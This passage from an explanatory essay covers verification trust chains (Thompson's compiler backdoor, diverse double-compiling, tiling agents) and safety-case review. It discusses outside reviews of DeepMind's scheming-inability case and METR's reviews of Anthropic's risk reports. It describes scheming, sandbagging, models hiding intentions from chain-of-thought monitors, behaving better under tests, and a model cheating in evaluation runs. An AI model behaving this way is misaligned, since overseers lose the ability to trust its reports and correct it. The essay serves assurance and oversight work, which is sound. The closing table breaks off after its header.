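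Jared Davis's Milawa (2009) takes a different route. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only very small proof steps, which makes proofs extremely long. Davis then built a series of more capable checkers on top of it. Each comes with a proof, accepted by the checker before it, that anything the new checker accepts also has a proof in the original small steps. If □′ stands for the new checker's proofs, the theorem is

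$$\Box' P\rightarrow \Box P.$$

Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the formula implies only that the new checker is as trustworthy as the original, not that *P* is true. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to verify the original checker, down to the machine code.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the best-known warning about the bottom of the chain in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Most C compilers are written in C, so programmers use an old copy of a compiler to build the next one. Thompson described how to exploit this:

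1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Build the compiler, then restore the original, clean source.

From then on, people can't detect the corruption by reading the source, but every compiler they build from it with the corrupted program is corrupted too. A corrupted compiler could also recognise the folder gate's source code and leave out the search for an approval. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves.

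David A. Wheeler replied in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) and in a 2009 dissertation. The auditor needs the suspect compiler *A*, its published source *s*, and a second, independent compiler *B*.

1. Compile *s* with *B*. Call the result *A*₁. Its instructions differ from those of *A*, because *B* chose them, but it should do the same things.
2. Compile *s* with *A*₁. Call the result *A*₂.
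3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has not been tampered with, then *A* and *A*₁ are two versions of the same program, so they must produce the same file from the same input. Compiling *s* with *A* produces *A*, and compiling *s* with *A*₁ produces *A*₂, so *A* and *A*₂ should match. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, neither *A*₁ nor *A*₂ has them, so *A* and *A*₂ differ.

The method works only if *B* compiles *s* correctly and contains no attack aimed at *s*. The compiler has to give the same output every time, and the auditor needs the exact source and settings that produced *A*. The computer that runs the comparison must also report the result accurately. A match then shows only that *A* corresponds to its source. If someone put the secret password in the source itself, both files will contain it.

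*B* can be slow, and it can even have bugs or back doors, as long as they do not affect the compilation of *s*. When Wheeler checked the popular compiler GCC, he used an Intel compiler as *B*. To escape detection, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers and make the corruption in Intel's reproduce the one in GCC.

Wheeler's method is a good example of checkers confirming one another. The agreement counts as evidence because the result would have been different if either compiler had been corrupt on its own. Two checkers that accept everything would also agree, but their agreement would be worthless.

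### Do proofs need readers?

Abramson's letter was one of many responses to a paper that questioned program verification itself. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read its proof, restated it, found other proofs and used the result elsewhere, rather than because a proof exists. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group had contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

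According to the paper, proofs about programs can't go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read, so people could only believe them blindly. The paper predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program, and that if one did, the result would be dangerous because engineers would remove their other safeguards. Any failure would then be massive, like the sinking of the *Titanic*. The paper also noted that somebody has to turn informal wishes into a specification, and that this step can't itself be formal. One of its examples is the payroll of the French national railway, which has more than 3,000 pay rates.

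Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, had already attacked a 1977 version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. Dijkstra agreed that mathematicians need to communicate, but objected that the paper simply described program proofs as long and ugly, then concluded that nobody would share them. Researchers were in fact exchanging short, elegant ones. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport rejected the idea that a "general election" could decide whether a theorem is correct, and said that programmers who could only test their work were like geometers before Euclid. Lamport later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, because it took the most naive advocates of verification as typical.

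Joshua Turner, in another letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, argued that a formal specification is just another program, about as long as the one it specifies and just as likely to contain bugs. That is a fair worry for the French railway. It applies less to the folder gate, whose formula fits on one line, although that formula had a fault too.

The prediction about "VERIFIED" was wrong, as CompCert, seL4 and Keel show. De Millo and colleagues were right that belief depends on a community, but the community does not have to read every proof. People who trust the checker don't need to read the long Lean proof behind Keel, so they can concentrate on the checker and the specification. Lean's kernel has been through a process very like the social one the paper describes: programmers rewrote it many times, mathematicians built a huge library on it, and in the summer of 2026 people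 attacked it and repaired it.

Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) returns to the paper because AI coding has made verification popular. AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand, and they also make proofs easier to produce. According to Aktagon's (2026) summary of the essay, which has the same title, Gavran accepts that proofs gain credibility socially, but sees this as an argument against one reason for verifying programs, not against verification itself. In Gavran's view, as summarised there, AI has greatly weakened the claim that automatic verification is out of reach. The best surviving objection is that reliability also needs peer review, reuse of proven designs and several layers of defence.

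Gavran is less worried about the "VERIFIED" stamp. He thinks it is dangerous only if one assumes the worst about tools and engineers. That seems too optimistic. Most of the programs that Vempaty and colleagues studied had no postcondition, so even a careful engineer could read too much into Dafny's verdicts on them.

Keles adds a reason to take the social argument more seriously now. People trusted CompCert and seL4 partly because experts reviewed them at length, other researchers built on them, and a vacuous theorem would have ruined the reputations of the people who published it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, but the number of reviewers has not grown as much. Kernels can check all the new proofs, but most of the specifications will probably get far less scrutiny than those of CompCert and seL4 did.

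Some doubts cannot be settled by either proofs or readers. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that programmers knowingly make assumptions that are not quite true, for instance that the processor never overheats. Each assumption must be dealt with, but not necessarily by a proof. A fan and a temperature alarm can deal with overheating. It is sensible to end the chain with links that rest on tests, spare parts and experience, and the people relying on them should know which links those are.

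### Trusting a successor

The regress is especially awkward when the verifier is an agent that builds its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

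Suppose agent *A* takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. *A* is considering whether to build *B*, which follows the same rule and also uses *T*, but finds proofs faster. *A* can't predict what *B* will do, since *B* would then be no improvement. It knows only that *B* will take an action *b* if *B* has a proof that *b* is safe. To approve *B*, then, *A* has to prove for every possible action

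$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only if it already proves that *b* is safe. If *T* proved this for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including wiping the payroll records. So if *T* doesn't prove harmful actions safe, *A* can't approve *B*, even though *A* relies on the same *T* for its own decisions.

One way around this is to give *B* a weaker system. Start with *T*₀, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and build *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way. An agent that uses *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The chain ends there, and each successor uses a weaker system than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a construction that replaces the fixed countdown with an unspecified number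 κ. Parent and successor then use the same axioms, and each agent trusts its successor with κ − 1 in place of κ. This trust holds only while κ is above zero, and the axioms do not fix its value.

The obstacle disappears if *B* has to hand over its proof before each action. *A* can then check the proof and conclude for itself that *b* is safe, without assuming anything about *B*'s other proofs. Proof-carrying code works this way, and the method suits a gate, which stays in place and receives every request. It doesn't help an agent that switches itself off and leaves everything to its successor.

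Another approach is to give up certainty. An agent that reasons with probabilities only has to expect its successor's choices to turn out well, not prove that the successor is always right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block such agents, though Armstrong did not show that they would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches some first results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance and does not revise it as it learns more.

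## How is a safety case checked?

To check a safety case, a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether it adds up.

Serious failures are often too rare to assess just by testing the whole system, although that would be simpler. An airliner's critical systems should fail less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers therefore combine tests with proofs, reviews and past experience, and explain in a written argument how these fit together.

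### A safety case for the folder gate

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are true-or-false statements about the system. Evidence includes test results, proofs and audits. An argument explains why evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims support a larger one. Together they form a tree with one top claim and evidence at the tips of its branches.

Suppose the payroll manager receives about 100 write requests a year, and that in a trial 2% of the agent's requests would have done harm, for example by entering a wrong salary. The company's top claim is that *over the next 12 months, the chance that the agent does lasting damage to the payroll records is below 5%*. Three claims support it:

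| | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The agent can change the folder only through writes that the manager has approved | The machine-checked proof, the payroll staff's review of the formula, and an audit of every program and account that can write to the disk or send approvals |
| Refusal | The manager refuses about 90% of harmful writes | A test in which the manager refused 18 of 20 planted harmful writes |
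| Recovery | Staff undo any harmful write that gets through before the next payday | A drill in which staff restored a file within 20 minutes, and a log showing that they corrected all six errors reported last year in time |

Apart from the proof, hardly any of this is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The manager could refuse 18 of 20 planted writes and still approve the next three harmful ones. Safety engineers call non-deductive steps like this inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence could overturn it. (The mathematical induction in the gate's proof is a deduction, despite its name.) Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives an example that appears in most safety cases: the engineers searched for hazards properly and dealt with all those they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. An accident caused by a hazard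 nobody thought of would refute that conclusion.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research the safety of critical software, proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A case meets their standard, indefeasibility, if no remaining credible doubt would change its conclusion. Other doubts may remain if the case's authors have examined and deliberately accepted them.

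Under this method, steps should be deductive wherever possible. Authors can usually make a step deductive by adding a side-claim, which states the condition under which the smaller claims imply the larger one. In Graydon's example, the side-claim would be that the engineers have found every hazard. For the gate, it is that the agent can do lasting damage only through a harmful write that the manager approves and the staff fail to undo.

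Graydon objects that this only moves the uncertainty from the step to a premise. That is true, and the argument is no stronger. But a reviewer can now see the premise and ask for evidence, which is harder when the premise is unstated.

### Reviewing the gate's case

A reviewer starts with the scope and the definitions. "Lasting damage" could mean a deleted folder or one wrong salary, so the reviewer gets the company to define it as any record that is still wrong on payday. The top claim does not cover leaks, although the agent can read the whole folder. The claim should also name the agent's version, because the 2% figure comes from a trial of one model. If the company switches models, it has to repeat the trial.

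Next comes validity. The reviewer assumes for the moment that the supporting claims are all true and asks whether the top claim follows. A hundred requests at 2% make two harmful ones a year, and the manager lets a tenth of those through, which leaves

$$100\times 0.02\times 0.1=0.2$$

harmful writes a year. If staff undo all of them in time, no damage lasts, so the top claim follows.

The reviewer then examines the method behind each step. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. The company measured that the manager refused 18 of 20 planted writes. The useful claim is that the manager refuses about 90% of real harmful writes. This follows only if the planted writes resemble real ones, arrive at the usual pace and give no sign that they are a test. If the company announced a test and sent all 20 in one afternoon, the result would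 be little evidence of how the manager behaves in normal use. The exact wording of a claim also matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, almost any system will eventually "pass *N* tests" if nobody counts the failures in between.

**How much does the evidence weigh?** Evidence can fit a claim and still be nearly worthless, because it would fit just as well if the claim were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

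$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}.$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result near zero means the evidence does not help distinguish a true claim from a false one.

A manager who refuses 90% of harmful writes has a 68% chance of refusing at least 18 out of 20. A manager who refuses only half has about a 0.02% chance, so the weight, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two chances, is about 3.5, which is very strong. But a manager who refuses 80% has a 21% chance, which gives a weight of only about 0.5. The test therefore rules out a careless manager but can't reliably distinguish one who refuses 90% from one who refuses 80%, who would let through twice as many harmful writes. A signed promise from the manager to read every request would have almost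 no weight, since careful and careless managers would both sign it.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't require numbers here. It often helps just to ask how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were false. They also show that new evidence adds most when the existing evidence would not have led anyone to expect it. So another 20 planted writes by the same author would probably add less than 20 by someone who knows different payroll tricks.

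**Finding a defeater.** Bloomfield and Rushby's paper gives a classic example of misread evidence, involving American military aircraft in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. But the count excluded aircraft that had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that hits to the engine were bringing aircraft down, so the engines needed the armour.

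The gate's recovery claim has the same weakness. The log shows that staff corrected every error reported last year, but it can't include errors that nobody noticed. In the drill, the organisers told staff which file to restore. This suggests a defeater: *nobody may notice a harmful write once the manager has approved it*.

Philosophers would call this an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a wrong salary that went unnoticed for months. In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer attaches the defeater to the claim. Until somebody investigates the defeater, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported.

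The reviewer asks the payroll staff what they check before payday. They only compare the total wage bill with last month's, so they would miss a modest raise for one person, and the defeater holds. If nobody notices the harmful writes that get through, at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of lasting damage within the year is about 18%, well above the promised 5%.

The fault is in the office's procedures, so rewording the argument would not help. The company decides that before each payday a second employee will compare every changed figure with the signed form that authorised it. The recovery claim now has two parts: this employee notices harmful changes, and staff can restore the records. If tests show that the employee catches 90% of harmful changes, about 0.02 harmful writes a year remain, and the top claim holds again.

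The repair needs checking too, because a change that looked plausible to the manager may also look plausible to the second employee. If the second employee catches only half of what the manager missed, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year and the top claim fails. So the company should test the second employee on planted writes that the manager has already approved. The first test produced only two of these, so the company will have to plant more.

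Some doubts are too small to be worth removing, such as the possibility that a fire destroys the office and the backups on the same night. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors accept a doubt if its risk is below a stated threshold, but they also consider the total, because a hundred minor doubts may be intolerable even if ten are not. Another approach, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), counts how many of the identified doubts, or defeaters, have been resolved, such as nine out of ten. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and an author could presumably improve the score by listing trivial defeaters that are easy to resolve.

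Finally, someone should argue against the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Against the gate, the team might point to January, when everyone's salary changes and the agent sends 40 requests in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had answered. The manager's good result came from quiet weeks with only two requests each, so it is weak evidence of how the manager would do in January.

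The company could limit the number of requests per day or repeat the test in January. It could also keep planting occasional harmful writes for as long as the gate is in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, recommends such monitoring as one way to handle doubts about conditions after deployment.

### Can a number express confidence in a case?

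The gate's top claim already contains a probability. Many top claims do not, and managers may still want to know how confident to be in them. Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate this by multiplying the confidence in all the supporting claims, but in any sizeable case the result is always very low. They no longer recommend this method for general use.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses different rules for different kinds of step. If two independent methods support the same claim, the rule is to multiply the doubts. Suppose tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. The rule then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent. If that is 90%, the final figure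 is 89.5%.

This result is odd, because the tests alone gave 95%, and more evidence in favour should not lower that. The report has a more cautious rule for methods that overlap, which takes the higher of the two figures and would give 95% here. Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway had examined 12 earlier ways of calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method avoids these problems because they apply it only to arguments that people have already judged sound. They also attach little importance to the absolute values and mainly use the figures to compare parts of a case, which seems the right use for them.

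### What reviewers miss

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them checked three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. The two found 29 fallacies in a case for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, 2 in a case for storing nuclear waste in Swiss clay, and 14 in a preliminary case for Europe's whole airspace. They assessed the reasoning, not the safety of the systems.

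One claim in the first case was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements said only that parts of the training had been specified. In the airspace case, the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it didn't cover what happens when controllers hand an aircraft over at a border.

The two reviewers agreed on only eight of the 45 fallacies. This somewhat exaggerates their disagreement, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring fault while the other marked it every time. But each also found two ambiguous passages in the first case, with no overlap. A company that hires only one reviewer should expect that reviewer to miss many faults.

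### What can a machine check?

If the claims are written as symbols, a logic tool can confirm that

$$(\text{control}\wedge\text{refusal}\wedge\text{recovery}\wedge\text{side-claim})\rightarrow\text{top claim},$$

together with its premises, yields the top claim. It would have confirmed this for the gate's original case too, when the recovery claim had no proper support. The tool can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it has no way to find out what the payroll staff do before payday.

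Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, checks the shape of a case. It makes sure that there is a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption or an accepted doubt, and it works out which claims an open defeater affects. It does not interpret the claims, so it would accept a fire-extinguisher certificate as evidence that the manager refuses harmful writes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's overview page, *Assurance 2.0*, newer tools can use a language model to translate the claims into logic and then search for contradictions and gaps. (The page also mentions that outsiders have used the method to review a Google DeepMind safety case.)

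Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further by proposing that software automatically block an AI system's release if its recorded safety properties don't meet a policy. In one example, a question-answering system counts as "truthful" if its data are certified and it retrieves the right documents often enough. A program can easily check both conditions. But a system could retrieve the right document and then misreport it, so somebody still has to judge whether the definition is adequate.

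Graydon doubts that formalising safety arguments is worth the trouble. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed it in some form. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none gave substantial evidence for them. The drawbacks are clearer, because managers, operators and maintenance engineers use a safety case for as long as the system runs, and few of them read formal logic. An operator who wants to change a procedure must be able to tell which assumptions the change would break.

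Supporters of machine checking reply that human reviewers are unreliable, as the fallacy study shows, and that machines could add precision. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) propose machine-checked cases but accept that people are the main readers. Bloomfield and Rushby compromise by keeping the claims in ordinary language and restricting only how they fit together.

The fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found mostly support Graydon's position. They include irrelevant evidence, ambiguous words and missing evidence, and a logic checker would miss nearly all of these once someone had entered the faulty step as a premise. Writing out the side-claims might have exposed some of them, such as the assumption that nothing goes wrong between regions, but the people who wrote and read the side-claims would have found them, not the checker.

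### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades. Only a few years before the fire, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft that should have exposed the danger but did not. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

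Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, thinks the method encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is confirmation bias. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

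Assurance 2.0 incorporates much of this advice through its defeaters and countercases. In eliminative argumentation, a related method, the writers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. Neither method removes the bias completely, because the writers still choose which doubts to record. In the payroll example, the company had a drill, a log and a clear argument, but nobody asked who would notice a wrong salary until an outsider did.

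In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York defend safety cases against the charge that they are a rubber stamp. The researchers accept that this is true of bad ones, which they call "paper safety". They argue that a good safety case documents real decisions, made through risk management that starts before anyone builds the system. In that process, engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted the remaining risk.

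The paper gives a sensible account of how to write a safety case, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. It cites their wide use, including a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard diagram notation, but the Nimrod had a safety case and still crashed. The paper doesn't compare accident rates with and without safety cases, so it leaves Leveson's charge partly unanswered.

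The paper's criticism of AI developers and the researchers who advise them is more convincing. They cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but tend to write their own after training, to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper objects that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. It also criticizes a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the template goes straight from something measured to something useful.

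Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI companies should publish reports on risk instead of safety cases, which he says have bad effects on how people think. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk.

Under their approach, the payroll company would have asked, before building a gate, whether the agent needs to write to the folder at all. If the agent only drafted changes and a payroll clerk typed them in, the company would need neither the gate nor the proof about it, though it would still depend on the clerk reading the drafts.

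## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

The most detailed outside reviews so far concern two developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A team without inside access examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published and mostly found gaps in the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, saw confidential material when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and it found errors of fact as well as gaps in the argument.

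### The case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm, even if its goals were bad.

One branch of the argument says what severe harm would require. A misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans (*S*), and would also need at least basic situational awareness (*A*), meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are overseeing it. The other branch uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. With *H* for severe harm, the argument is

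$$H\rightarrow(S\wedge A),\qquad \neg S\vee\neg A,\qquad\text{therefore}\quad \neg H.$$

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a reviewer has to ask what the symbols stand for and whether the premises are true.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did both. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped invent. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

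The case never defines "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

"Internal deployment" is just as vague. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in code for Android could affect billions of people, so the confidence required depends heavily on which one DeepMind meant.

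The reviewers also had no description of the system's parts and surroundings, so they couldn't tell whether the claim was about the language model alone or also about the tools, memory and safeguards around it. A model that fails a test without tools might pass it with them.

The reviewers couldn't establish what DeepMind's safety case was for. Gemini's public documentation cites it, which suggests that it supported a decision to release the model, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 purposes that DeepMind might have had, from supporting the release to preventing regulation. They then applied the standard appropriate for a release decision, which is harsh for a paper that may have been only research.

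DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. During that time, its engineers would be trying to make the models better at planning and at understanding people because customers want these abilities, which a model would also need in order to scheme.

DeepMind argues by analogy with employees that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to get past oversight. It says ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need to be at least as skilled. DeepMind labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that asserts it.

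The reviewers responded with two accidents in which people with access to a powerful system caused large losses without any stealth, because ordinary controls failed. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million.

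The CrowdStrike outage refutes DeepMind's premise as worded, that people under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses were less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate sabotage. A saboteur can't count on the luck that let CrowdStrike's error through, but one who can disguise a single harmful change as an honest mistake may not need to be exceptionally stealthy. DeepMind offered almost no evidence against this possibility.

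The reviewers weighed the test results as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They judged that the stealth tests moderately support the claim that Gemini cannot match top humans at stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it cannot match them in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

One reason for the weak verdicts is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose. DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini hadn't done this. Gemini may lack the situational awareness to recognise a test and the stealth to fail it convincingly, but the evidence for this comes from the same tests, which it may have failed on purpose.

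The team also wrote three countercases, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than about the organisation that builds and uses it. On oversight, the team returned to the analogy with employees, noting that AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone could read, and may all make the same mistake at once.

### Which steps were worth the effort?

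In the first week of the review itself, each member read the case alone and listed doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the findings that the team later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. Reading alone kept members from settling on the same few concerns, which matters because Greenwell and colleagues had found that different reviewers notice different faults.

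The team found the CrowdStrike argument, which is probably the review's strongest point, by searching for counterexamples. It also worked out its own list of ways the model could cause harm. This was slow, but it showed that the model could cause some disasters without stealth or awareness, for example by being unreliable in an important system.

Weighing the evidence formally was less productive. The two people who did it found that it made them think carefully, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful". They gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

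Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the safety case early because it was missing definitions and a system model, and asked DeepMind to supply them before continuing. That would have saved much of the four person-months they spent, some of which they used to fill gaps that DeepMind could have filled in an afternoon.

The reviewers thank Phuong for clarifications, but the main text reports no response to their findings. They say the gaps are typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to challenge. Their conclusion that Assurance 2.0 works well deserves some caution, because a co-inventor of the method was on the team and nobody reviewed the same case by another method for comparison.

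### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, much as a safety case does, that its current models pose low risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the one on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In that report, Anthropic considered nine ways these models might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

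METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training had penalized the model for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to leave them out, which would mislead anyone monitoring its reasoning.

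Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published report could hardly have discovered this.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee said nothing that substantially conflicted with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. The process was therefore good at catching honest mistakes but would have been weak against deliberate deception by the company.

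METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version had only 3 significant and 9 minor issues, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, again concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". This time METR had two major objections.

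One concern was that Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, while measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which its predecessor did. However, METR had not checked both models in the same way.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but three had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and METR reported that all of them changed their answers.

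The same survey supports another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI automates research. While reviewing that report, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", and METR had repeated the error in its own earlier review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further faults. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The survey's title and opening line also told people that it would help rule a danger in or out, which might have influenced their answers.

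METR concluded that the survey was inadequate evidence and that, based on the report alone, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It agreed anyway because it had tested the model itself and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report after seeing METR's draft, which allowed METR to remove two significant and six minor issues. Anthropic was also expected to correct the survey result in the other report. METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions, and METR (2026) recommends that readers of the research review use the original. Publishing both is good practice because a review of only the corrected text would not show what the reviewers had originally found.

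From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.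 The public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the private one, so access to the private version mattered here too.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

### What access changes

| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |
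| --- | --- | --- |
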